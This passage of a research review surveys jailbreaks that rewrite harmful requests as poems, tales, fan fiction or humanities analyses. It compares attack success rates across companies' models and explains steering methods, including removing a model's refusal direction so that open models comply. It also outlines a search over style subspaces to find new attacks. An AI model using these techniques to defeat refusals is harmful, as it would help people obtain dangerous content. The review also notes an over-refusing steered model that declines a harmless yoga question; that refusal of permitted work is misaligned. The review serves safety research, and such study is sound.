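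The scoring rules probably inflate the rates for rewrites. The three judge models receive the answer without the request and are instructed to mark it unsafe when in doubt. To count as safe, an answer must meet several conditions, including an explicit or implied refusal. Plain harmful requests mostly draw flat refusals, which are easy to label. A rewritten request may instead draw a vague essay on a theological debate that neither refuses nor gives any real help, and a judge following the rule about doubt would mark it unsafe. Galisai and colleagues report no human-labelled sample that would show how often this happened. DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote the attacks, served as a judge and was one of the models under test.

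### Differences between companies

The table below compares the companies whose models appear in all three Icaro Lab studies. The columns for hand-written poems and for the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* show the average of the published rates for each company's models.

| ASR | AILuminate in prose | AILuminate in verse | Hand-written poems | Tales | Humanities rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
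| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% | 48% | 17% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% | 50% | 42% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% | 53% | 66% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% | 91% | 63% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 80% | 91% | 42% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% | 87% | 75% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% | 85% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% | 80% | 74% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the lowest rates in the first four columns, and Anthropic alone has the lowest in the fifth. Because the columns differ in their attacks, requests and judges, this consistency is better evidence of a real difference between companies than any single column. The difference is one of degree, since hand-written tales still worked on these two companies' models about half the time.

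A model's rate of harmful answers to plain requests is a poor guide to its rate on rewrites. Qwen3-Max answered 2.9% of the standard benchmark's prose requests harmfully, close to the 2% for Anthropic's models, but it answered 55% of the verse versions harmfully.

Company averages also hide large differences between models. OpenAI's 42% on the humanities rewrites averages 56% and 60% for its two open-weight models, 30% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen's average fell from 91% on the tales to 42% on the humanities rewrites, partly because different models were tested. Its four newer models, from the 3.5 and 3.6 series, scored between 29% and 41%, while Qwen 3 Max Thinking scored 64%. The newer models' lower scores could be a sign of better safety training, but no experiment has tested them on the older attacks.

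### Fan fiction and the plain control

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), a group outside Icaro Lab and mainly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, tried to find out which part of a fictional rewrite makes the attack succeed. *Voices Across Registers* uses twelve subgenres from Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site, including screenplays, slow-burn romances and stories told in letters. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini sample passages from a subgenre, and it wrote a request for a short scene in the same voice, with the harmful behaviour as part of the action. They call the voice and conventions of a subgenre its register.

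The study drew 290 harmful behaviours from HarmBench and JailbreakBench and tested eight models. Six were small open-weight models, and the others were Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The published rates for Gemini and DeepSeek change in increments that suggest each was tested on only about 30 behaviours.

The average ASR was 73% with a fan-fiction register and 28% with six existing attack templates. The experiment did not test plain requests, so there is no baseline for either figure. The fan-fiction requests were also longer than the templates. When the researchers lengthened the templates to match, the average ratio of fan-fiction ASR to template ASR fell from 3.1 to 2.2, so length seems to explain part of the gap. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ASR was 57% with the fan-fiction register and 53% with the templates, too close to establish a difference.

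The most useful part of the study pairs each of the twelve registers with each of seven structures. Six structures come from the existing templates. The seventh is a plain control that keeps the register and the request for a scene but adds no structure.

| Structure | Template alone | With a register |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain control) | – | 77% |
| Vivid narrative | 39% | 83% |
| Narrator without restrictions | 14% | 75% |
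| Gradual escalation | 21% | 74% |
| Happy ending | 28% | 63% |
| Poetry | 35% | 60% |
| Story within a story | 30% | 57% |

The other rows differ from the plain control by only one line of instruction, so comparing them with it isolates the effect of adding a structure to a request that already has a register. Adding a structure mostly lowered the rate. Poetry lowered it by 17 points, and only the vivid narrative beat the plain control by a statistically significant margin. Adding a register to a template raised the rate by 25 to 61 points, which suggests that register matters more than structure.

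The control does not separate register from fiction, since every condition that uses a register also asks for a scene. Separating them would require two more conditions, a scene in neutral prose and a direct request in a fan-fiction voice. A separate set of requests provides some indirect evidence that fiction isn't the whole explanation. All of them asked for scenes, yet average ASR ranged from 68% to 89% across the twelve registers, with screenplays highest. But subgenres also differ in their plots and in how much practical detail readers expect, so voice alone does not explain this spread.

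Luo and colleagues also tested two defences and concluded that both widen the relative gap between fan fiction and the templates. The first, a safety reminder added to the system prompt, cut the ASR from 73% to 34% for fan fiction and from 28% to 8% for the templates. The researchers stress that the average ratio between the two doubled, from 3.1 to 6.3. But the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 26, and the reminder blocked more than half of the fan-fiction attacks that had worked. SmoothLLM, which corrupts parts of the prompt and takes a vote, was less effective, leaving the ASR for fan fiction at 48%. For a company deciding whether to add the reminder, the fall in absolute rates matters most.

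### What changes besides the style

A frightened tone may give the model information about the user, and fiction poses the same problem more strongly. A person who asks for a scene in a novel, or an analysis of a folktale, appears to want something different from a person who asks for instructions. If a model complies because it classifies the request as a novelist's, it has misjudged the request's purpose, and the style may have contributed only by making the fictional purpose believable.

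Two of the Icaro Lab experiments can be roughly compared because both use a model to rewrite AILuminate prompts. One mainly changes the form to verse, while the other, which uses humanities rewrites, adds an interpretive task. Both tested five of the same models: Claude Haiku 4.5, the two gpt-oss models and two Llama 4 models. Their average ASR was 5% in prose, 25% in verse and 53% with the humanities rewrites. All five had a higher ASR with the humanities rewrites than with verse, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 9% to 56%. The size of the increase from verse to the humanities rewrites is uncertain because the studies used different judges and scoring rules. Still, the results suggest that the added task contributes at least as much as the literary form.

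Bisconti and colleagues at Icaro Lab largely accept this for their tales, which they describe as combining an unusual style with a fictional frame and a competing task. They treat the poems as closer to a pure change of style.

Rewriting a request as a poem changes more than its form. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) found with one open model that moving the explicit harmful words between the prose and verse versions changed whether the answers were safe. Verse may therefore work partly by replacing words that usually trigger a refusal, which an attacker could also do in prose.

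### Whether the answers are usable

An answer labeled harmful may not help anyone cause harm. The poetry study's rubric counts an answer as unsafe if it gives actual instructions or merely engages compliantly with a harmful request, so an answer that agrees and then offers a few generalities could be counted as unsafe. The tests with altered spelling and scripts showed that compliant answers may rarely contain specific harmful content.

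The fan-fiction study has the best evidence on this point. One expert from the research team read 200 answers without seeing the judges' labels, and counted an answer as a success only if it contained usable harmful content for the requested behaviour, not just fiction without operational detail. The expert agreed with the judges on 99 of the 100 answers they had called successful, but also counted as successes 48 of the 100 they had called unsuccessful. If the sample is representative, the true success rate for fan fiction would be closer to 85% than 73%.

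This is reassuring about the judges but leaves some doubt about whether the answers are usable. The only expert was a member of the team, who judged the answers by reading them. The audit didn't address whether a procedure in a screenplay is correct, or whether it goes beyond what a search engine would turn up. The Icaro Lab studies have no comparable check, and their interpretive tasks seem especially likely to draw long answers that sound technical but contain little of use.

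### Withheld prompts and replication

Icaro Lab withholds its hand-written poems and tales on safety grounds. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, the security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed and called for the data to be released. In the paper on tales, the researchers say that full disclosure would make the attack easy to copy, and that their description is enough for qualified people to reproduce the method. They offer access case by case to researchers who ask. That is a reasonable compromise for the weapons prompts, but it leaves nobody outside the lab able to check for semantic drift.

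*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025), an essay that reports no new experiment, adds that language models wrote most of the poems and judged the answers. It also points out that the study does not separate metre, rhyme and metaphor, and that it covers only English and Italian. The researchers list both limitations themselves. Queiroz calls for independent replication, which matters because one group produced the poems, the tales and the humanities rewrites. A commenter on Schneier's post wrote that DEXAI sells services related to AI ethics and so has a commercial interest in the findings.

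The fan-fiction study is a partial independent test of Icaro Lab's poetry attack, because it modelled one of its six templates on that attack. Without a fan-fiction register, the template's success rate averaged 35% over the eight models, close to the original 43%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it reached only 15% to 20%, where Icaro Lab had measured 67% for machine-made verse and 100% for hand-written poems. The two studies used different requests, judges and methods of writing the poems, and the Gemini result seems to be based on only about 30 behaviours. The result is a reason not to treat 67% or 100% as a fixed property of that model, and it makes a rerun with Icaro Lab's own verses more worthwhile.

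The newest models in these studies came out in spring 2026. All the rates describe the tested models at their default settings and can't be assumed to hold for later releases.

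## How writing style is located inside a model

Rewriting a request as a poem or tale changes more than its style, so counting harmful answers can't isolate the effect of style. Some researchers instead look for style in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Most of them have harmless goals, such as making a game character talk like Shakespeare, but the same methods can help in a search for attacks.

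### From pairs of answers to a style direction

The usual method starts with pairs of answers that have the same content but different styles. One pair might be "The Moon's gravity raises the tide" and "'Tis the Moon's pull that lifteth up the tide". Another might be "Yeast gives off gas, so the bread rises" and "The yeast doth breathe, and so the loaf doth rise".

Suppose a model computes only three numbers at the layer of interest, where a real model computes thousands.

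| | Plain | Archaic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tide | (1, 2, 6) | (5, 3, 6) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Bread | (0, 3, 2) | (4, 2, 2) | (4, −1, 0) |

The third number depends on the topic and is the same in both versions of an answer, so subtraction removes it. The average of the two differences is (4, 0, 0). Dividing this average by its length, 4, gives the style direction (1, 0, 0). Adding 4 times this direction to the plain answer about tides gives (5, 2, 6), close to the archaic version's (5, 3, 6). Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes.

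Averaging loses the second number, because 1 and −1 cancel out. Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps it. SVD finds perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of the total squared length of the differences. If the differences are the rows of a matrix *D*, then:

*D* = [4 1 0; 4 −1 0]

*D*ᵀ*D* = [32 0 0; 0 2 0; 0 0 0]

The squared singular values are 32 for the direction (1, 0, 0) and 2 for the direction (0, 1, 0). The first direction accounts for 32/34, or 94%, of the variation, and the second accounts for the other 6%. The style subspace is the plane spanned by these two directions.

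The dot product of a new answer's activations with each direction gives its style coordinates. An answer with activations (3, 2, 9) has style coordinates 3 and 2, so its projection onto the subspace is (3, 2, 0). The method treats the remaining (0, 0, 9) as content. On the first direction, the plain answers average 0.5 and the archaic ones 4.5, so the new answer lies 62.5% of the way from plain to archaic.

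Principal component analysis (PCA) is closely related to SVD but subtracts the average first. Applied to these differences, PCA would subtract (4, 0, 0), which is the shift the two pairs share. That would leave (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the top direction would be (0, 1, 0), along which the pairs differ.

If the archaic answers are also longer or vaguer than the plain ones, the subtraction keeps that difference too, so the "style" direction partly measures length or vagueness.

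### DRESS and editing inside attention heads

In *Dressing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a method called DRESS on this idea and tested it on Qwen1.5 14B, an open model. They took styled answers from Shakespeare's plays and from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel, and had GPT-4 write plain versions in modern language. The questions in a play are also in an old style, so they added everyday questions and had GPT-4 write the styled answers.

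DRESS edits attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier words. For each head, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish styled answers from plain ones using only that head's activations. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes and ran SVD on the differences between styled and plain activations in each. Every layer contained some heads whose probes could distinguish the styles, so information about style is spread across the layers.

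As the model writes each word, DRESS moves the activations of a selected head by an amount *α* along each direction *i*:

*α*ᵢ = *λ*(1 + *γ*ᵢ)*β*ᵢ

Here *β*ᵢ is how far the average difference extends along direction *i*, and *λ* sets the overall strength. The factor *γ*ᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and depends on where the current word is relative to the styled average. In the three-number example, *β* is 4 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so DRESS would not move an answer along the second direction.

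The researchers also tested a version without *γ*. It adds the same vector at every word, which amounts to using one cleaned-up direction per head. The table shows their overall score, which is the product of the scores for style, similarity to the unedited answer and fluency.

| Overall score | Shakespeare | *Dream of the Red Chamber* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| Best competing method | 26.8 | 23.5 |
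| DRESS, same edit at every word | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| DRESS | 28.9 | 29.1 |

Nearly all of DRESS's advantage over earlier methods comes from adjusting the edit word by word. When the edit was fixed, using a whole subspace worked hardly better than those methods.

Ma and colleagues checked the subspace in one randomly chosen head. Plain and styled answers separated clearly along the subspace's two strongest directions and overlapped almost completely along the next two directions outside it. This is decent evidence that the subspace captures style, at least in that head. The subspace may also capture content, and ruling that out would require checking that answers on different topics overlap inside it.

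### Style and truthfulness

A follow-up by Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, suggests that some content does get into the style subspace. They found that editing a model towards Shakespearean English could make its answers false. One edited model answered that certain birds can add numbers as well as people can.

To find out why, they derived a truthfulness direction in each head by subtracting the activations for untruthful answers from those for truthful ones. They compared it with the style direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Style and truth directions from different heads were almost perpendicular. Within a single head, the similarity was further from 0, whether positive or negative, if the head was sensitive to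 both style and truth. The reported p-value of 0.0011 is too small for the reported *t* of 2.71, which gives at least about 0.007, but the difference would still be statistically significant.

Their method, StyliTruth, keeps the style subspace unchanged and removes from the truth differences any component that lies in it. Suppose a truth difference is (3, 0, 4) and the style direction is (1, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0, 4), which is perpendicular to the style direction, so the method can steer truthfulness without disturbing style. Shen and colleagues report that StyliTruth balances style and truthfulness better than earlier editing methods.

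StyliTruth protects truthfulness from style edits less well than the reverse. The model still uses the original truth direction, (3, 0, 4), so a push along the style direction, (1, 0, 0), still moves an answer along it. StyliTruth can compensate by adding truthfulness back elsewhere, but the overlap stays in the model. The same would apply to any overlap between style and refusal.

### One direction per style

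In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (March 2026), Xu and Sheng computed a single direction for each style. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through a model with and without a system prompt asking for the style, and averaged the differences in activations at the end of the prompt. Each direction therefore represents a stylistic instruction the model has just read, whereas DRESS's directions come from finished answers and represent styled text.

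Xu and Sheng changed the model's weights, rather than steering it, so that it amplifies whatever it already writes along the chosen direction. On Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o judged that 95% of the edited model's answers had the right style, averaged over eight styles that included happy, concise, French and poetic. With a system prompt instead of the edit, the figure was 99%, and the answers also scored higher for quality, at 7.62 out of 10 against 7.13. Xu and Sheng write that editing produces much higher adherence than prompting, but their own table shows the opposite.

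Editing produced mixed styles more reliably than prompting. Adding the pessimistic and poetic directions together gave the intended mix in 95% of answers, and adding emoji and poetic gave it in 92%, compared with 75% for a system prompt for a mixed style. Being able to combine styles by adding their directions is good evidence that these styles are roughly linear in the model. But Xu and Sheng could not produce a convincing botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids this way, because a direction can only bring out patterns the model already has.

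They also derived a jailbreak direction by subtracting the average activations for harmful prompts from those for successful jailbreak prompts. They removed this direction from two models and measured the share of unsafe answers.

| Unsafe answers | Llama 2 7B, harmful requests | Llama 2 7B, jailbreaks | Llama 3 8B, harmful requests | Llama 3 8B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2% | 92% | 5% | 25% |
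| Style direction amplified | 4% | 91% | 7% | 25% |
| Jailbreak direction removed | 0% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Removing the direction stopped most of the jailbreaks. However, a model that refuses everything would score even better, and the published tables do not show how often the safer models refuse harmless requests.

The middle row matters more for style attacks. Amplifying a style barely changed how often the models gave unsafe answers. When an edited model refused, it usually gave a short standard refusal without the style. Xu and Sheng suspect that the refusal signal overwhelms the style signal. If so, pushing a model towards a style is not enough to make it comply. But their eight styles did not include Shakespearean English, which had the largest effect in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

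### Style axes without labels

DRESS and the single-direction method both need someone to name the style in advance. Mallavarapu and Gu's *Sampling Reveals Style* (September 2026) instead finds styles from the variation among a model's own answers. For each prompt, they sampled 30 answers at a high randomness setting, averaged each answer's activations at the second-to-last layer, ran PCA on the 30 averages and kept the top two directions. To name a direction, they steered the model both ways along it and had Llama 3 8B describe the difference between the two texts in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

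Eight people had separately listed the style sliders they would want for each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5 4B, the best of the four models, 72.8% of the discovered axes matched something people had asked for. The axes covered 43.6% of each person's requests. With only two axes per prompt and about four requests per person, the axes could have covered at most 51.7%.

The researchers compared this with a baseline that used a separate model to turn the same 30 texts into embeddings (numerical summaries) and then ran PCA on them. Only 38.4% of its axes matched, and many of them tracked length or shared vocabulary. This suggests that the activations contain information about style that is harder to get from the text. But the baseline is weak, because its embedding model was built to compare meanings and so tends to ignore style. A model trained to recognise authors would have been a stronger baseline.

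The matching was also lenient. A label counted as a match if its embedding was similar enough to that of a requested phrase, so "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". With 245 requested phrases in the pool, some matches must be due to chance. Human ratings of the steered texts are more convincing. People judged the label mostly or highly accurate in 75.6% of ratings.

The method failed on DeepSeek 7B Chat, where only 35.3% of the axes matched, slightly fewer than with the text-only baseline. The model's top directions mostly reflected the layout and structure of the answers. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that training for strict formatting may have caused this, and that style may lie in weaker directions they did not examine, but they tested neither idea. A style subspace may therefore be harder to find in some models than in others.

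### Whether style separates from meaning

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (September 2026) ran the best test of whether style can be separated from content. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, they used a sample of a person's writing to steer models to rewrite a text in that person's style. They split style into seven aspects, such as tone, syntax and structure. For each aspect, they had a language model paraphrase the sample with that aspect reversed, then subtracted the paraphrase's activations from the original's.

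The paraphrases often changed more than the aspect they targeted. GPT-4.1 scored 200 of them for each of six aspects. The targeted aspect changed most in 98.5% of cases for vocabulary, 93.5% for tone, 63.5% for perspective, 50.5% for figurative language and 25.5% for structure. It is hard to reorganise an argument without also changing its sentences and words. Poems and tales depend heavily on figurative language and structure, so they are probably among the hardest styles to isolate.

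The seven directions were all broadly similar. After the researchers removed the strongest shared component, which they call a backbone, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite ways. They interpret this as conflict between aspects, but part of it comes from the subtraction itself, because removing what a group of vectors has in common tends to leave remainders that point away from each other. They acknowledge that the backbone may also be partly an artefact of the model that wrote the paraphrases.

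A further experiment gives better evidence that the remainders matter. Steering with the backbone alone scored 0.267 on style similarity. Adding the remainders raised the score to 0.339, and adding them with their direction reversed lowered it to 0.153. Both additions change the vector's length by about the same amount, so steering strength can't explain the difference between these two scores. An author's style evidently takes more than one direction to describe.

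Tran and colleagues tested how well steering preserved meaning by increasing its strength and comparing the output with the source text. Similarity to the author's style rose to a peak, beyond which similarity in meaning dropped sharply. Choosing the strength separately for each text gave the best balance, with scores of 0.48 for style and 0.69 for meaning. Steering along one general direction had preserved more meaning (0.80) but scored only 0.055 for style.

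The trade-off between style and meaning does not always hold. On the test set of Reddit posts with Qwen3 4B, the multi-aspect method beat the general direction on both. The meaning score is also based on comparing embeddings, so a change of wording can lower it even if the meaning survives. Still, the sharp drop at high strengths means that style can be separated from content only for moderate edits, and stronger ones risk changing the meaning.

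### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used the same subtraction to find a direction for refusal. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They did this at many layers and word positions, then kept the difference that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

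Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. To remove a direction *r* of length 1 from activations *x*, they subtracted the component that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

If the refusal direction *r* were (0, 0, 1), removing it from (3, 2, 9) would give (3, 2, 0). Removing the refusal direction from all layers made 13 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests. On HarmBench, the attack success rate for Qwen 7B rose from 7% to 79%. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 0% to only 23% with the default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, but reached 80% without that prompt. This suggests that a model can still follow an instruction to be safe after its refusal direction is removed.

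Other studies have found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) found several refusal directions that were distinct but not perpendicular. It also mentions earlier work that split refusal into perpendicular components and found some linked to narrative and role-playing, which hints that genre and refusal may share some of the same space. The number of directions may depend on training, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions.

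In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues studied how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. They counted a set of directions as sufficient if adding them caused refusals, removing them stopped refusals, and further directions made little difference. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

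On both models, one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Several different directions each worked about equally well, so this result is compatible with the studies that found many directions.

SVD and simple averaging found a working direction in both models, but PCA found one only in Qwen. PCA subtracts the average difference before it looks for directions, and for refusal the average difference is the signal. This probably explains why PCA failed on Llama, but not why it succeeded on Qwen.

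When refusals were caused by an instruction to refuse everything, removing even five directions had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer structure. Their evidence is weaker here because they derived these directions from finished answers, but the safety directions from requests. Five directions derived in another way might have worked.

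### Overlap between style and refusal

The obvious next step is to calculate the cosine similarity between a style direction and the refusal direction at the same layer of the same model. Apparently nobody has published this measurement for a writing style such as Shakespearean English or verse. Wang and colleagues list language styles among the behaviours still to be studied. The closest measurements are of personality traits and output formats.

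Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the directions for traits such as sycophancy and openness overlap with the refusal direction in six open models. They steered each model along each trait and attacked it with a simple jailbreak. In five models, the attack success rate rose when the trait's direction pointed against refusal and fell when it pointed towards refusal, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

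The correlations are very strong, although each seems to rest on only about nine traits. But removing the part of a trait that overlapped with refusal typically reduced the trait's effect on the attack success rate by only 15% to 25%. Overlap with the single refusal direction therefore predicts well which traits are dangerous, but most of their effect on refusal doesn't depend on that overlap.

The best evidence on format comes from Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*. They derived a direction for JSON using only harmless prompts, which they compared with and without a request for JSON. Steering Llama 2 7B along this direction raised the attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests from 0% to 11.5%. JSON also worked as a jailbreak in *Jailbroken*.

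Xiong and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. JSON steering pushed 58% of the harmful requests across the line. The plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances, so the exact percentage means little. A more reliable test would measure, in the full activation space, how far JSON steering moves a request along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.

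That distance depends on the size of the style shift as well as its angle. A shift of length 10 with a cosine similarity of −0.2 to the refusal direction moves the activations 2 units against refusal. A cosine of −0.2 is much larger in magnitude than the cosine between two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is typically about 0.016. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 between a persona direction and the refusal direction in two models.

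The six stylistic instructions in Xiao and colleagues' experiment would make a good test set, because their effects on the attack success rate are already known. If overlap between the style directions and the refusal direction explains those effects, Shakespearean English should move activations furthest against the refusal direction, and the request for a list should hardly move them along it. Researchers could compute the style directions from harmless prompts alone. Poems and changes of tone would need a separate measurement using pairs of plain and styled requests, because the style directions described here come from instructions or the model's answers.

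## Searching for attacks along style directions

A tester who can run a model can steer it to many points in a style subspace and count the harmful answers at each one, without having to predict which styles weaken its refusals. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that does this for text styles, turns the point with the most harmful answers into a written instruction, and tests that instruction on other models. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, in work on speech, images, automated judges and authorship.

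### Why such a search could be cheap and readable

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A style instruction of 20 tokens has 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible forms, most of them nonsense. A style subspace with three directions and ten settings along each has only 1,000 points. Neighbouring points should also produce similar behaviour, so a search can improve an attack in small steps. This is harder with written instructions, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, say that optimising directly over prompts is infeasible because there are so many and they do not vary continuously.

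The advantage of searching a subspace shrinks quickly as the subspace grows, since ten directions with ten settings each give 10 billion points. Scoring also takes a lot of compute, because testing 1,000 points on 50 questions each requires 50,000 answers. Prompt searches don't try every possible prompt, so the fair comparison is with a good prompt search, which may need only a few dozen tries.

Searching a style subspace might also produce attacks that a person can understand. Searches that change a prompt one token at a time often end in gibberish. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) produced fluent text by optimising a point in a model's input space and having the model turn it into text, but fluent text does not necessarily explain why an attack works. A point in a style subspace might correspond to "very terse and slightly archaic" writing, which a developer could add to the safety training.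 This works only if the directions can be clearly named, which SVD does not guarantee.

### Four stages and a harmless example

A full search would have four stages:

1. Choose a point in the style subspace.
2. Steer the model to that point while it answers a set of test questions.
3. Score how often the behaviour of interest occurs and how much meaning the answers lose.
4. Turn the best point into a written style instruction and test it on the model without steering.

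The tester repeats the first three until the scores stop improving.

As a harmless example, take a model that nearly always ends its gardening advice with a note that planting dates depend on the local climate. The behaviour of interest is leaving out this note. The tester steers the model to three points and measures the share of answers without the note, and how much meaning the rest of the answer loses on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is:

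score = behaviour rate − 0.5 × meaning loss

| Point | Behaviour rate | Meaning loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly terse | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Terse and proverbial | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Riddling verse | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

Riddling verse removes the note most often, but a gardener might not be able to tell from it when to sow anything. The terse, proverbial style is the best attack because it removes the note half the time and keeps most of the advice.

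The result depends on the chosen weight of 0.5. With any weight below 0.4, riddling verse would win. The winning margin of 0.05 could also be due to chance, because with 50 answers per point, the difference between the two behaviour rates has a standard error of about 0.1. Even if the meaning scores were exact, the tester would need about 740 answers per point to make the margin twice its standard error. The highest of 1,000 noisy scores is also likely to have been raised by chance, so the tester should score the winner again on new questions.

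Another weakness is that the formula averages behaviour and meaning separately. The answers in verse that lack the note may be the same ones that are unintelligible. It would be better to count only answers that leave out the note but still give the advice.

Measuring meaning is harder in an attack. The unsteered model refuses, so a steered answer shares almost no meaning with the refusal, even if it is exactly what an attacker wants. The tester would have to compare the steered answer with the request instead.

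In the last stage, the winning point might become the instruction "Answer in the short, sure sentences of an old almanac." If this instruction removes the note from 45% of answers, any user can get the effect by asking for that style. If it removes the note from only 10%, most of the effect depended on steering, which users of a chat assistant can't do.

### Searches over speech styles

The best evidence that a guided search over styles can beat random choice comes from speech. *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) defined 70 speaking styles by combining seven emotions, five age groups and two genders. For each harmful request, GPT-4 reworded the text to fit the emotion, and a speech synthesiser read it in the chosen voice. The researchers trained a small network on 200 requests to pick a style for each new one, then tested it on 50 others, with three tries per request.

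| ASR | Plain speech | Random style | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 17.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
| MERaLiON | 4.0% | 35.1% | 37.8% |
| Ultravox | 4.0% | 14.8% | 16.9% |

The learned choice added about 13 points on the first two models. On the other two it added 2 or 3, and 2 points is one request in 50. The absolute rates also depend on the judge. The rates here come from a classifier that checks whether the model answered directly. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was 22.2% with this classifier, but a judge based on Llama Guard found policy violations in only 7.6% of the answers.

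The researchers also tried 20 styles on six requests and found that the best style varied by request. A search that produces a single instruction can therefore find only the best compromise across requests. An attacker could run a new search for each request, but this would undo much of the reduction in search effort.

They next used the network trained on Qwen2-Audio to choose styles for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without further training. On GPT-4o, this raised the attack success rate by 2.1 to 9.5 points, depending on which existing attack they combined it with. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen styles for these two models, so the rise may come from expressive speech in general rather than the network's choice of styles.

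Qian and Li compared a fixed set of six ways of speaking with their own rebuilt version of StyleBreak, allowing each six tries per request. On Qwen2-Audio, the fixed set succeeded on 44 of 95 requests and StyleBreak on 27. The rebuilt version may not perform as well as the original, so the true gap could be smaller. But fast speech, one of the six ways of speaking, succeeded on more requests by itself than StyleBreak did, and it is not among StyleBreak's 70 styles, so the choice of styles to include can evidently matter more than the search method.

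### Searches over image styles

*Adversarial Style Optimization* (2026) describes a search over image styles for attacks on models that accept images. The researchers took existing attacks that use an image, redrew the images in a pool of styles, such as pencil sketch and film noir, and kept the style that worked best on the target model. They then used reinforcement learning to tune an image editor within that style.

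The tuned styles raised the attack success rate in 19 of 20 combinations of attack, benchmark and model, and lowered it by 1 point in the other. The average rise was 3.6 points and the largest was just under 8. In an ablation on two open models, choosing the best ready-made style added 1.7 points on average, and tuning it added another 2.4. By these figures, tuning accounts for 58% of the gain, though the paper credits tuning with the vast majority.

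Even that share may be too high, because the training procedure keeps retrying images that have not yet worked. If the published rates count a success on any try, some of the rise comes from the extra tries.

The design is a useful template for text attacks because it tests a broad pool first and then searches near the best candidate. But its gains were small, and tuning an image editor takes far more work than applying a filter, so a similar search may not be worth the effort.

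### A search over text styles

In the closest published search over text styles, *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) looked for edits that make a model judge score an answer higher without changing the answer's meaning. The search didn't involve refusals. A bandit algorithm chose among eight kinds of edit, such as changes of length or tone, and had 25 tries per answer. It favoured edits that had raised scores for similar answers but also explored less-tried ones.

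In a test on automated paper reviews, guided choice among the eight edits raised the average score across five judges from 6.5 to 7.5. Repeatedly rewriting the text for clarity raised it to 7.1, more than half of the gain, and choosing randomly among the edits raised it to 7.4. The varied list of edits therefore added about 0.3, and the guided choice added less than 0.2. The speech results were similar for MERaLiON and Ultravox, where random styles did almost as well as the learned choice.

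Edited answers that fooled one judge usually failed on the others. All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and to italics, but other features affected their scores differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave lower ones. If the effect of style on refusals varies as much between models, a point in the style subspace that works on one model may be useless on another. However, scoring formatting is very different from deciding whether to refuse, so this is only a reason to test transfer early.

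Panda and Rai tried a fixed list of tones one at a time. Yang and colleagues use a similar list but add a guided way to choose from it. Their method does not use the judge's internals or a style subspace.

### From a style vector to a written instruction

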